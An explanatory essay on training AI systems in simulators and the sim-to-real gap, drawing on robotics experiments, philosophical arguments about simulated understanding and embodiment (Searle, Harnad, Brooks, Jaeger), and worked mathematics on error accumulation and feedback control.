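# Simulated and real-world intelligence: what success in a simulator shows, and why unpredictability matters

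## What the question means and the terms it needs

A simulator is a program that stands in for an environment, such as a road, a workshop, a customer with a complaint or a computer network. Developers use simulators to train and test AI systems, mostly for practical reasons. A simulated robot that falls over breaks nothing. A test can run again under exactly the same conditions, which no physical test allows, and a modern simulator can run thousands of robots at once, faster than real time. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, credit simulation with four-legged robots that cross rough ground and drones that have beaten human champions at racing. They also warn that a system can do very well in a simulator only because the simulator is inaccurate in some way. How much success in a simulator shows about the world outside depends heavily on the task, and explaining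 why requires a few terms.

"Simulated intelligence" can mean competence that a system shows inside a simulated environment, or an imitation of thinking that has the outward signs of intelligence without the real thing. The psychiatrist and philosopher Thomas Fuchs has the second meaning in mind in *Human and Artificial Intelligence*, where he looks for criteria that separate human intelligence from the artificial kind. Either can occur without the other. A student pilot in a flight simulator has a real mind, though the aircraft is simulated. A chatbot that handles refunds for a shop deals with real customers and real money, whether or not it thinks. This report is about competence inside simulated environments. It discusses imitation of thinking only where an argument about that competence depends on it, as when somebody argues from the philosopher John Searle's claim that a program merely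 manipulates symbols that the program must fail once its surroundings change.

### How a simulator works

A program can simulate a bedroom with an electric heater. At any moment the program holds a state, which consists of the temperature of the air and the walls, the weather outside, and whether the window is open. The heater's controller receives only part of this as its observation, say the reading on a thermometer by the door. The controller then picks an action, heater on or heater off. The program's transition model gives, for every state and action, the probability of each possible next state. With the air at 18 °C and the heater on, there might be a 90% chance that the room is half a degree warmer five minutes later and a 10% chance that its temperature is unchanged. The program draws the next state according to these probabilities and returns a new thermometer reading and a reward,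 say one point if the thermometer shows between 19 and 21 °C, and the controller then picks its next action.

A controller's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In this bedroom, the policy could be one line long, such as "on below 19.5, off above 20.5". In most current systems it is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers that turns past observations into the next action. Training adjusts those numbers to collect as much reward as possible. Aljalbout and colleagues write the quantity to maximise as the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number below one, makes distant rewards count for less. The whole arrangement is formally called a partially observable Markov decision process. It is "partially observable" because the policy receives the thermometer reading and not the full state, and "Markov" because the next state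 depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

Transfer means taking a policy trained in a simulator and using it in the real setting. This can work very well. Understanding AI's *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, a 2026 newsletter article, describes how the company Figure trained a simulated robot to walk and then moved the result to a real robot, which by the company's account walked "with no tweaks or changes". Simulation worked much less well for hammering a nail. Unlike a floor, which stays still, a hammer moves in the hand, and the simulator has to reproduce all the forces and frictions between them. A technique that depends on a slight error in those forces will fail on a real nail.

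A closed world is one whose possible events and rules somebody has listed in advance. In an open world, things can happen that nobody listed. A simulator that programmers write by hand is a closed world by construction, but a physical place can come close to being one too. Shakey, a mobile robot that the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1969 and 1972, drove between real rooms that had most of what makes a simulator easy, and pushed blocks about in them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks describes in *New Approaches to Robotics* how much Shakey depended on these rooms, which were carefully lit and bare except for large painted blocks and wedges, with dark baseboards that made the edge of the floor easy for a camera to find. Writing in 1991, Brooks knew of no mobile robot that had matched everything Shakey did in a more general setting such as an office.

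### The sim-to-real gap

The sim-to-real gap, or reality gap, is the difference between how a system performs in a simulator and in the real setting the simulator represents. If S is a policy's expected total reward in the simulator and R is its expected total reward in reality, the gap is |S − R|. Aljalbout and colleagues, who give this formula, call it the performance gap and use "reality gap" for the mismatch between the two environments. The distinction is useful because a robust policy can perform well in reality even if its simulator was a poor copy.

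A policy that fails completely in both the simulator and the real world has a gap of zero, so a small gap is a good sign only if the policy did well in the simulator. S and R are also averages, and two policies with the same average can differ a good deal in how badly they fail in the worst case.

The idea goes back to evolutionary robotics in the early 1990s, when researchers bred robot controllers by a computer version of natural selection. They relied on simulation because testing every candidate on a real robot took too long. In 1992 Brooks called it a near certainty that programs which worked well on simulated robots would "completely fail on real robots". Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) quoted that warning in *Noise and the reality gap* and tested it. They built a simulator of the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than six centimetres across, from careful measurements of its sensors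 and motors, and used it to evolve small neural networks for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and driving towards a lamp. One version of the simulator had no random noise, one had as much as they had measured on the real robot, and one had twice as much. They ran evolution five times for each task at each noise level, loaded the resulting networks onto the real Khepera, and scored out of ten how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

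| Noise in the simulator | Match with reality, obstacle avoidance | Match with reality, light seeking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured on the robot | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Twice as measured | 6.8 | 5.4 |

Each figure is the average of five marks that the researchers gave by eye, so the smaller differences mean little. Still, they never saw a case with no similarity at all, which was a far better result than Brooks had led people to expect. Jakobi and colleagues wrote that the Khepera was probably much easier to simulate than most robots, and they expected their approach to become less feasible rather quickly as a robot's interactions with its surroundings grew more complex.

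The gap has three parts, which need different remedies. The dynamics gap arises because the transition model is wrong. For example, a real heater stays hot after it switches off. If the simulated one goes cold at once, the policy will keep overshooting the target temperature. In the Khepera experiment, one controller always turned exactly ninety degrees in the simulator without noise, so it circled the room indefinitely and scored highly. The real robot's turns were never exactly ninety degrees, so it drifted off its circuit and ran into things because its network could not detect obstacles on one side.

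The distribution gap arises because real use brings situations that training or testing did not cover. The bedroom program can represent an open window, but if no training run included one, then even with a perfect transition model the policy would have had no practice for a January night when somebody leaves the window open. Faults in simulated sensors can have a similar effect. Aljalbout and colleagues count those separately, as a perception gap, but a camera image unlike anything in training is also an unfamiliar situation for the policy.

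The objective gap is the difference between what the simulator counts as success and what success is in reality, and better physics would not close it. The heater program awards points based on the temperature at the thermometer by the door, but the person in the room sleeps under the window, so a policy can earn every point while that person is cold. Similarly, the aim of the Khepera's obstacle-avoidance task was to cover as much ground as possible without crashing, but the score that Jakobi and colleagues used went up with wheel speed and with how evenly the two wheels turned over the whole trial. It had no term for ground covered, so a robot that lapped the same circuit could do well.

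### Where unpredictability comes from

A policy is reliable if it keeps working when something unexpected happens. Events can be unexpected for at least five reasons, some of which are much easier to build into a simulator than others.

The mildest kind of unpredictability is chance with known odds. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) called this "risk" and kept the word "uncertainty" for what nobody can measure. Knight argued that a business that knows the probability of every outcome doesn't need to predict any single one, because over many ventures its losses become a fixed cost. Risk is just as easy to handle in a simulator, where the programmer measures the noise on a sensor and has the computer draw random numbers to match.

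Chance is harder to deal with when the odds are unknown. A wheeled robot may meet loose debris, but few people could say how often, or how the bad patches cluster. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, simulators typically leave out such disturbances or replace them with simple bell-curve noise, which misses how they are correlated in space and time. Overestimating the noise can also fail. One of the light-seeking controllers that Jakobi and colleagues evolved with doubled noise was nearly perfect in the simulator but useless on the real Khepera robot, where it jittered from side to side and occasionally backed into the rear wall. When the robot faced the lamp squarely, its two light sensors each registered slightly too little to drive it forward. In the simulator, the extra noise kept pushing the readings over the threshold, but the real robot had less noise and got stuck.

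Sensitivity to small differences needs no chance at all. In turbulent air, fixed physical laws turn a difference too small to measure into a quite different outcome, so even a perfect model could not reproduce a particular gust. A simulator can supply gusts of the right general kind, which may well be enough for training. It cannot supply the one that will hit this drone this afternoon. (The same sensitivity allows small errors in a simulator to grow over a long run.)

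Knight's concept of risk requires knowing all the possible outcomes and the probability of each. Debris on the floor violates only the second condition, because it is a known possibility whose probability is unknown. If a guest hangs a wet towel over the bedroom thermometer, an event that nobody anticipated, the list of outcomes is incomplete, and the transition model has no entry to which anyone could assign a probability. Decision theorists make a similar distinction between small and large worlds.

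The last source is other agents who react. Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, said of walking that "the floor doesn't do anything," but people do react. Drivers who notice that an automated car always gives way may start to cut in front of it, and then the odds that engineers measured before the car arrived no longer hold. Simulated people are usually much simpler. Aljalbout and colleagues describe them as agents with preset motions and a few basic reactions, and a policy can come to depend on those simplifications. Reacting agents do not make a world open by themselves, though. In Go, the opponent responds to every move, but only with moves the rules allow.

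### Bodies and unpredictable settings

None of these five sources requires a body, although the field often sorts its systems by whether they touch the physical world. For instance, *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) defines its subject as systems that perceive, model and act on the physical world through continuous feedback, and distinguishes them from conventional digital AI. That distinction is a sensible way to mark out a branch of engineering but a poor guide to which systems will meet surprises.

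Brooks gave an example of each property without the other. An industrial spray-painting robot of his day had a body, and it corrected for gravity and for noise in its own machinery. But it did not perceive the shape of the object in front of it and went through a fixed series of movements. An airline reservation system has no body, but it handles thousands of requests a second, and its answers change as its database changes. Brooks called the airline system "situated", meaning that it deals with the here and now of its environment and not with an abstract description of it. Being situated is not quite the same as facing unpredictability, but the airline system does both, since no airline knows in advance who will cancel or which airport will close.

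Brooks went on to argue that AI research should be based on robots. *Intelligence without Robots* replied that robots were neither necessary nor sufficient, even for studying complete agents in real environments. It noted that operating systems and databases are also real environments, and that experiments in them cost less and require less expertise. Understanding AI makes a similar point about office work. Most of it happens on computers, but it still has a sim-to-real gap because almost every white-collar profession involves other people and the wider world, which are nearly impossible to simulate. For example, a settlement negotiation between two lawyers is much harder to predict than a robot's walk across a level floor, even if the lawyers negotiate entirely by email.

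## Whether intelligence in a simulation is a different kind of thing

Some differences between a simulator and reality are matters of degree. If the heater in the bedroom program cools too quickly, a programmer can measure a real heater and correct the number. Some philosophers and roboticists think there is also a difference that no such correction would remove. They think that however well a system does in a simulator, the competence it shows there is a different kind of thing from the competence it would need outside, and only resembles it. If they are right, improving simulators is a poor way to make machines reliable. Their case rests on several independent premises, some of which concern what a system understands rather than what it can do.

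### Simulated fires and simulated sums

The best-known premise is that simulating a process does not produce it. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) pointed out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a five-alarm fire to burn down the neighbourhood, or a simulation of lactation to produce milk. He saw no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to produce understanding.

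His main support for this is a thought experiment, the Chinese room. It was aimed at a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. Given a story in which a man storms out of a restaurant without paying because his hamburger was burnt, the program could work out that he had not eaten it. Searle imagined doing the program's work by hand. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and handing certain symbols back. He doesn't know that the batches are background knowledge about restaurants, a story and some questions, or that the symbols he hands back are answers. If the rules are good enough, his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He has everything that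 a computer running the program has, so Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

The usual objection is that the man is only part of a system that includes the rules and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, Searle argued, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Philosophers have argued about this exchange ever since.

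Searle stipulated that the Chinese room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, and his argument gives no reason to expect the room to become less reliable when the questions change subject. To predict failure from his argument, one has to add that understanding is what lets a speaker handle cases that the rules do not cover. That may well be true, since any actual set of rules is finite, but Searle's argument doesn't establish it.

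The comparison with fire also has a weakness, which Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter, two of Searle's best-known critics, pointed out. Although a simulated fire burns nothing, a simulated calculation is still a calculation. If a program simulates a pocket calculator adding 17 and 25, it returns 42, and a shopkeeper can charge a customer that amount. Searle conceded part of this, writing that his desk adding machine had "calculating capacities" and denying only that it had intentionality, the property of being about something. In his view, a computer that answers "4" to "2 plus 2" does not know that "4" means four. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes a stricter position, on which even a computer's calculation is only "as-if" calculation, though its answers are still correct.

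David Chalmers has proposed a way to tell which properties survive simulation. He calls a property an organisational invariant if a system keeps it through any change that preserves the pattern of cause and effect among its parts. Adding is an organisational invariant, because anything with the right pattern of causes adds, whether it is made of gears or transistors. Flying is not, because an aircraft on the ground can have all its internal workings in order and still not be flying. In the bedroom program, the simulated heater doesn't warm anyone, but the controller is a real controller, because it turns a thermometer reading into "on" or "off" in the same way whether the reading comes from a program or down a wire from the wall.

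Chalmers thinks that minds are like adding in this respect, but Searle disagreed. He imagined a man opening and closing valves in a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The pipes reproduce the pattern of the brain's activity, but Searle took it as obvious that neither they nor the man understands Chinese. He thought the pipes lack the power to produce mental states, which depends on the brain's physical make-up as photosynthesis depends on chemistry. The dispute is much more about understanding than competence, because both sides can accept that a machine without understanding might choose the right action every time.

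John Haugeland drew a related distinction between simulated and synthetic diamonds. A simulated diamond is another material that looks like diamond, whereas a synthetic diamond is real diamond made by people. Dennett noted that origin matters for some things and not for others. A chemically perfect copy of Château Latour is still a fake, but any vodka is real vodka, whoever makes it. Competence seems to be more like vodka. If a robot can carry a full tray across a crowded room, it does not matter where it learned to do so. Haugeland's distinction leaves open whether a simulator produces real intelligence or something that only looks like it, and appearance alone cannot settle the question.

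### Skill and the body

Hubert Dreyfus criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards. Drawing on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, he argued that people get through most of life by "skilled coping", in which they respond directly to a situation without consulting rules or a mental description of it. Peter Wolfendale (2021), in *Artificial Bodies and the Promise of Abstraction*, illustrates this view with the example of making tea in an unfamiliar kitchen, which is more typical of human problem-solving than proving that there are infinitely many primes. Nobody plans the muscle movements for picking up the cup, because the fingers fit themselves to its shape. If abstract reasoning grows out of this kind of skill, then it is a mistake to build a machine by starting with rules. A follower of Dreyfus could add that a hand-written simulator is itself made of rules, so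 a machine trained there copes only with things that a programmer has already described.

The reply is that Dreyfus was attacking programs with hand-written rules, and most current systems work differently. Wolfendale describes how a deep neural network gains implicit competence from training examples and stores it in a pattern of connections rather than as statements. A policy trained to walk contains no statement about what to do on a slope, so in this respect it is closer to Dreyfus's expert than to the programs he criticised.

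The rest of the objection concerns relevance. Wolfendale's example is a program that works out how to cook an omelette from a list of facts. Its programmer has to state that the eggs cook faster on a higher heat, and also that nothing changes if it starts to rain outside. The number of such statements grows rapidly as the program tracks more things. Researchers call this the frame problem. Networks learn from examples which details matter for a task, but Wolfendale thought they could not easily take in a wider range of inputs without retraining from scratch. He was judging the networks of 2021, and the limit he described came from their design, regardless of where they were trained.

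Wolfendale argues more broadly that "embodiment" covers many claims, whose defenders agree mainly on what they oppose. He separates three roles that a body plays in human thinking. Incarnation means that some physical thing does the thinking. Interaction means that the thinker and its surroundings affect each other in a continuous loop. Immersion means that thinking rests on an immediate practical grip on those surroundings, such as an experienced driver's feel for the width of the car. A simulated robot has incarnation because it runs on physical chips, and it has interaction even though its surroundings are a program. Immersion is disputed, but Wolfendale sees no reason in principle why a virtual body couldn't provide it. People already extend their sense of their own bodies to artificial hands, pool cues and instruments they operate from another continent.

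He also warns against assuming that all thought requires whatever makes human thought possible. Smale's theorem implies that a sphere can be turned inside out without a crease, provided that its surface can pass through itself. Nobody can do this to a physical ball, and for some time nobody could picture it. The mathematicians who eventually found a way included Bernard Morin, who was blind. Wolfendale takes this as evidence that thinkers with very different bodies can think about the same thing. His examples of a surgeon at a remote console and a player in virtual reality are less helpful for a system that has never been outside a simulator, because both people bring skills from years in an ordinary body.

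### Symbols and what they stand for

Searle's room raises the question of how symbols could come to mean something to the system that uses them. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared this problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone, where every definition leads only to more characters the learner cannot read. He proposed connecting some basic symbols to things through the senses, which he called grounding.

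Harnad (2002), in *Symbol Grounding and the Origin of Language*, used mushrooms to explain how words might get their meaning from experience. A creature that gets sick from eating some mushrooms learns to recognize those by sight, and can then give them a name. Another creature can avoid getting sick if somebody tells it that a toadstool is a white mushroom with red spots, but only if it already knows "mushroom", "white", "red" and "spots". Somebody must at some point have learned the basic words by dealing with the things themselves.

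A simulated robot could go through the same steps in a simulated forest. Powers, a critic of Harnad, suggested testing a robot in a virtual world like this. Harnad answered in *Harnad responds* that "virtual grounding is not grounding any more than virtual transduction is transduction". Transduction is the conversion of one form of energy into another, as when a camera turns light into an electrical signal. No light enters a simulated camera, so on Harnad's view its pictures are only more symbols. He also denied that anyone could unplug a virtual robot from its virtual world and plug it into the real one, and invited doubters to try it first with virtual planets.

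In the same reply, Harnad conceded that a modeller who had anticipated and encoded everything relevant could, in principle, get the complete blueprint for a fully capable real robot from virtual tests alone. He thought this extremely unlikely, because the modeller would have to be nearly omniscient. But if it happened, the real robot would be grounded. So Harnad's claim about meaning does not rule out getting competence from simulation.

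His 2002 paper makes a separate claim about practice. He wrote that designers always fail at some point to guess enough about the real world, and that a robot which works perfectly in its virtual world then proves helpless outside it. This is the sim-to-real gap, mostly the dynamics gap and the distribution gap, and it comes from omissions that a better simulator could repair one by one. Harnad warned against blaming such a failure on a bad "connection" between a good program and the world, because the fault may be in the program itself.

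Chalmers would dispute the claim about meaning as well. He argues that virtual objects are real digital objects, patterns in a computer that affect other patterns and the people who use them. If so, a simulated robot's word for "mushroom" refers to a virtual mushroom. Harnad could answer that this only connects one symbol to another. Even if Chalmers is right, the robot's ability to refer to virtual mushrooms is little evidence that it could safely pick real ones. A person who eats a poisonous mushroom in a forest finds out that it is poisonous. In the simulator, the programmer decides which mushrooms are poisonous, so if the programmer has mixed up two species, the robot will learn the same mistake.

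The real world doesn't correct every mistake either. Harnad imagined a rare toadstool that looks just like an edible mushroom and harms only the eater's great-grandchildren. Nobody could learn to avoid it by tasting it, so a robot trained in a real forest would know no more about it than one trained in a simulated forest. The real forest still has the advantage of supplying corrections that the programmer didn't think of.

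Harnad and Searle disagree about what a robot's senses would add. In *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad wrote that a chatbot that deals only in words can connect them only to other words. He thought a language model "would have a shot" at grounding its words if it were also an independent robot that could learn to recognise and handle the things its basic words refer to. Searle thought that cameras and motors would make no difference to understanding. He imagined himself inside the robot's head, receiving some Chinese symbols from a camera and handing back some that move the legs. He argued that he would not know the symbols did this, and would understand no more than he would without the camera and motors.

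### The world as its own model

Rodney Brooks reached a similar position from engineering. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) proposed the physical grounding hypothesis, that an intelligent system must have its representations grounded in the physical world through sensors and motors. Brooks thought that robots had little need for an internal description of their surroundings, because "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so the robot's task is to sense it properly and often enough.

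His robot Allen shows what he meant. Allen had sonar sensors but no map. It treated each echo as a force pushing it away, with nearer objects pushing harder, and moved in the direction of the combined force. It would sit in the middle of a room until somebody approached, then scurry away without hitting anything. A robot with a map would have had to detect the person, update the map and plan a route, and it would have made mistakes wherever the map was out of date.

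Brooks also argued from evolution that moving around and sensing a changing environment is the hard part of intelligence, and that language and expert knowledge are fairly simple once it is in place. By his account, single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and the first vertebrates about 550 million years ago, while writing is less than 5,000 years old. The same timeline could also mean that progress sped up because symbols were the key invention, and that AI researchers can therefore start from symbols. Brooks rejected this reading because the mobile robots of his day that relied on symbols did worse than his own. That comparison was reasonable evidence in 1990, but it didn't test whether a robot could learn its skills in a simulator.

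Brooks's slogan is compatible with simulator training, because it concerns what a robot should consult while it acts. A policy trained in a simulator can still take a fresh reading from real sensors at every step once it runs on a real robot, much as Allen did. The slogan has a limit, though, because nobody can consult the world about things that haven't happened yet. A robot carrying wine glasses up a staircase can't trip to find out what happens and then choose otherwise. To compare actions before taking them, robots and people both need some sort of model.

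The hypothesis is stronger than the slogan because it makes a physical connection necessary for intelligence. That would rule out the database programs that *Intelligence without Robots* proposed to study alongside robots. These programs have no motors, but they operate in a real environment rather than a simulation, so one that deletes a customer's records causes a real loss.

### Whether an algorithm can be an agent

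Brooks (1991) argued in *Intelligence Without Reason* that the design of computers was partly to blame for AI's direction, because it had shaped how researchers pictured thought, although intelligence in living things works quite differently. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) draws on theoretical biology and uses this contrast to argue that no algorithm can be an agent. He defines an agent as something that sets and pursues its own goals, and he thinks that even bacteria qualify.

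His reason is that a living cell makes itself. Its metabolism produces proteins and fats, some of which form the cell's outer membrane and the pumps in it. The membrane and pumps keep conditions inside the cell steady, and the proteins need those conditions to fold into working shapes. Each part of this process depends on the others, and if the process stops, the cell dies. The cell therefore has a goal that nobody gave it, which is to keep going. An algorithm, like the heater's controller, gets its goals from somebody else, and it can sit in storage indefinitely without being harmed.

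Jaeger adds that computers keep software and hardware as separate as possible, so that the same program can run on many machines. Cells don't have this separation, because the machinery that reads a cell's genes is itself a product of those genes. He argues that putting software into a robot does not remove the separation, because engineers still have to supply the sensors, the motors and the rules that connect them to the program. Finally, he argues that living things face problems that nobody has defined for them, whereas algorithms only work on problems that have already been defined. He concludes that algorithms only mimic agency, and he would like to rename the field "algorithmic mimicry".

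Competence may not depend on agency, even if we accept Jaeger's definition of agency. A bacterium sets its own goal but cannot play chess, and Jaeger grants that algorithms outperform people at chess, Go and complicated scheduling. A taxi driver is no less skilled because passengers choose every destination. Goals set from outside can create an objective gap, but a badly chosen goal does the same damage to a heater controller trained entirely in a real bedroom.

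Jaeger does claim that algorithms cannot perform as well as living things when a problem is ill-defined, when information is misleading or when the situation calls for a new way of looking at it. The main question is whether self-maintenance is what gives living things this advantage. Jaeger's example is a bacterium that tells food from poison using mechanisms that evolution selected over a very long time. Training also selects what works, though by a standard that people choose. Jaeger would say that this difference is decisive, but he gives no experiment that varies only the source of the goal.

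Like Searle, he draws the line between living things and programs. A delivery robot in a real street and its simulated double in a simulated street are on the same side of that line. If he and Searle are right, every AI system lacks something important, whether or not it was ever trained or tested in a simulator.

### The same weights in a simulator and a robot

Engineers can copy a trained policy's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, from the computer that runs the simulator to the computer inside a robot without changing them. Figure's account of its walking robot describes such a transfer. Copying a policy this way is the most direct challenge to the idea that intelligence in a simulation is a different kind of thing.

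Let J(π, E) be the expected total reward of a policy π in an environment E, where the environment includes the robot's body. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between J(π, E_sim) and J(π, E_real). The policy is the same in both, so any difference between the scores must come from the environments. If the real camera delivered exactly the same readings as the simulated one, in the same order, the network would output exactly the same actions (given the same random numbers, if it uses any). So if the simulated performance lacks something that the real one has, the lack cannot be due to the program alone.

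This also clears up Harnad's remark about unplugging a virtual robot. A virtual robot consists of a policy and a simulated body. Harnad was right that the simulated body can't leave the computer, just as a virtual planet can't. But engineers take only the policy out of the simulator. Like the heater's controller, the policy was real all along, and only its readings were simulated.

A defender of embodiment can accept all this and reply that competence belongs to a system and its environment together, as fit belongs to a key and a lock, rather than to the program alone. Brooks's robots Tom and Jerry illustrate this. They were two identical toy cars, each with four simple sensors and a control program small enough for a single chip with 256 logic gates. One part of the program drove the car towards anything that moved, and another stopped it when something was too close in front. Together these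 made the car chase things while staying back a little. No part of the program was responsible for keeping a distance while chasing, and the car did so only when it met a moving object. If competence is like this, then J(π, E_sim) and J(π, E_real) describe two different pairings, and using the same π in both guarantees nothing about the second.

I think of the reply's weakness as one of scope.

On the pairing view, any change of surroundings creates a new pairing, just as leaving a simulator does. This includes a robot moving from one warehouse to another, or a driver moving from a flat city to the mountains. People still call the driver competent because enough of the skill carries over. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. By that definition, a simulator is one more environment, and how much its results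 show depends on how much it has in common with the others. To establish a difference in kind, defenders of the pairing view would need to identify something that every real setting has and every possible simulator lacks.

### Three signs of a difference in kind

Arguments about meaning and agency may never be settled, but a difference in kind that affected reliability should show up in how systems behave. One sign would be that skills learned in a simulator do not transfer to reality at all. Researchers could test for this by running two copies of the same network on the same robot, one trained in a simulator and one untrained. If the trained copy scored highly in the simulator but did no better than the untrained one in reality, its training would have taught it nothing about the world. A single case would prove little, because a bad simulator could produce the same result. The pattern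 would have to hold across many tasks and many carefully built simulators. Partial transfer would weaken the comparison with fire, because a simulated fire does not burn real things even slightly.

Another sign would be a failure that remains however good the simulator becomes. The sim-to-real gap should shrink as developers correct a simulator, but it may stop before it reaches zero. The fair comparison is with a policy that learned the same task in the real setting. Only failures peculiar to the simulator-trained policy would count, which excludes crashes that both policies suffer in an unforeseeable gust of wind. This comparison also separates Jaeger's claim from a claim about simulators, because he would expect both policies to fail at ill-defined problems. The evidence can never be complete, since nobody can build every possible simulator, and a gap that stops shrinking may only mean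 that engineers have run out of ideas or money.

The remaining sign concerns which systems fail. If a physical body is what matters, as Brooks's hypothesis suggests, then failures should follow the lack of a body. If unpredictability is what matters, they should follow the setting, whether or not the system has a body. Most examples mix the two up, because robots usually work in messier places than programs do. Four kinds of case keep them apart:

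| System and setting | Failures to expect if a body is what matters | Failures to expect if unpredictability is what matters |
|---|---|---|
| Robot on a fixed production line | Few | Few |
| Robot in a crowded street | Few | Many |
| Program that sorts records in a fixed format | Many | Few |
| Program that negotiates with strangers | Many | Many |

Both explanations predict the same results for the production line and the negotiation, so only the robot in the street and the program that sorts records can help us decide between them. If the robot coped well with the street while the program kept failing at its orderly records, that would support a difference in kind that depends on bodies.

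## How small errors in a simulator become large failures

A policy can fail outside its simulator simply because the transition model is slightly wrong, even if the simulator and the real world don't differ in kind. This mismatch is called the dynamics gap, and its effects vary widely. If the simulated friction is 10% too high, one robot may walk just as well in the real world while another falls over. The harm depends largely on how long an error can build up and on whether the policy detects and corrects its effects. Training can increase the harm because it tends to select policies that depend on the simulator's errors.

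### A limit on the damage

In a 2002 paper on reinforcement learning (training by reward), the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved a version of the simulation lemma, which limits how far a policy's simulated and real scores can differ, given the simulator's error in a single step. That error, e, is the total variation distance, or the largest difference between the simulated and true probabilities of any event at the next step. If the simulated chance that the bedroom warms by half a degree is 90%, and the true chance is 89%, then e is 0.01.

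Suppose that in every state, the total variation distance between the simulator's next-state distribution and the real one is at most e. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and γ is the discount factor, the simulated and real values of a policy differ by at most γe/(1 − γ)².

The formula comes from comparing a run of the policy in the simulator with a run in reality, matched so that the two separate as rarely as possible. The chance that they separate at any one step is at most e, so the chance that they have separated after t steps is at most t × e. Once they separate, their rewards can differ by up to one point per step. Adding up t × e over all future steps, with each step discounted by γᵗ, gives the formula. It contains a square because a longer task gives errors more chances to occur and also leaves more steps after each error in which rewards can differ.

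With γ = 0.99, the highest possible total reward is 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. If e is 0.01, the lemma allows simulated and real total reward to differ by up to 99. A policy with a perfect score in the simulator could score as low as 1 in reality, so the lemma guarantees almost nothing. If e is 0.0001, the difference is at most about 1.

These are worst cases, and the formula overstates even those. After 100 steps, t × e exceeds 1, which is impossible for a probability. The chance of at least one separation in t steps is 1 − (1 − e)ᵗ, and using this instead lowers the limit from 99 to about 50.

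A walking robot that earns one point for every step it stays upright could lose those 50 points. In the simulator it never falls and scores 100, but in reality it has a 1% chance of falling at each step and cannot get up again, so its expected score drops to about 50. If it could get up after losing a single point, the same 1% error would lower its score by only about 1 point. The lemma has to allow for the robot that stays down, because e doesn't measure whether a robot can recover.

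Total variation also ignores how far apart two outcomes are. Suppose a simulated robot always puts a cup down 10 centimetres from the table's edge, and the real one always puts it down 10.1 centimetres from the edge. The simulated and real outcomes never match, so e is 1, its highest value, although a millimetre would rarely matter. For errors like this, it is more useful to ask whether the distance between simulation and reality grows.

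### How long a forecast lasts

Small differences shrink in some systems and grow in others. If two identical bedrooms start the night at 18 and 19 °C with their heaters off, both cool towards the temperature outside, and by morning they are almost equally cold. But when a ball bounces through a field of pegs, a tiny difference in where it hits the first peg becomes a larger difference at the second.

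If differences grow at a steady rate λ, a forecast stays useful for a time of about

(1/λ) × ln(tolerance / initial error),

where the tolerance is the largest error that the user can accept. Suppose the ball's position is known to within 0.1 millimetres, the error doubles every second, and the forecast is useful until it is wrong by 10 centimetres. The error can then grow a thousandfold, which takes about ten seconds. Halving the initial error adds only one second. To forecast twenty seconds ahead, somebody would have to measure the starting position a thousand times more precisely, to a ten-thousandth of a millimetre.

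Improving the simulator's physics runs into the same problem, because each small mistake shifts the simulated ball slightly, and the shift grows as an error in the starting position does. Even a simulator with the right equations makes such mistakes, since it moves time forward in short steps and approximates what happens in between. Aljalbout and colleagues note that these errors can accumulate and degrade performance over long tasks. Shorter steps reduce these errors but take more computing time.

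However, the formula applies to predicting a particular course of events, which many tasks do not require. Someone balancing a broom on their palm keeps it upright by watching it and moving their hand, without knowing which way it will lean in ten seconds.

### Why feedback can rescue a wrong model

A one-line model of balancing shows how much watching helps. Let x(t) be how far the top of a pole is from upright at step t, in centimetres, and let u(t) be the correction a controller applies:

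x(t+1) = 1.5x(t) + u(t) + noise.

Without correction, each step makes the lean 1.5 times as large. An offset of 0.01 centimetres grows to about 33 centimetres in 20 steps.

Suppose the simulator uses 1.4 where the true number is 1.5. In the simulator, the ideal correction is −1.4x(t), which brings the pole upright in one step. On the real pole, it leaves 1.5x(t) − 1.4x(t), or a tenth of the lean, and the next step leaves a tenth of that. Noise still pushes the pole about, but the pole's typical lean is only about half a percent larger than it would be if the controller used the correct number.

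The same simulator is useless for planning the corrections in advance. Suppose a pole starts 1 centimetre off, and ignore the noise. In the simulator, one correction of −1.4 brings it upright, where it stays without further correction. If a real machine replays this plan without measuring the pole's position, 0.1 centimetres of lean remains after the first step and grows to more than two metres by the twentieth, though a real pole would have hit the floor long before then. The simulator's error is the same in both cases, but only the first controller takes a new reading at every step, as Brooks recommended.

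Feedback can also fail if the simulator leaves out a delay. If the correction is −kx(t), the lean shrinks only when k is between 0.5 and 2.5. The controller with k = 1.4 is well inside that range, but suppose the real sensor's readings arrive one step late. The controller now responds to the lean from one step earlier, and the pole swings from side to side, about 18% farther with each step. Knowing the exact figure of 1.5 would not help, because a controller with k = 1.5 would make the swings grow by about 22% per step. A gentler correction with k = 0.7 would steady the pole, but an engineer who didn't know about the delay would have little reason to choose it.

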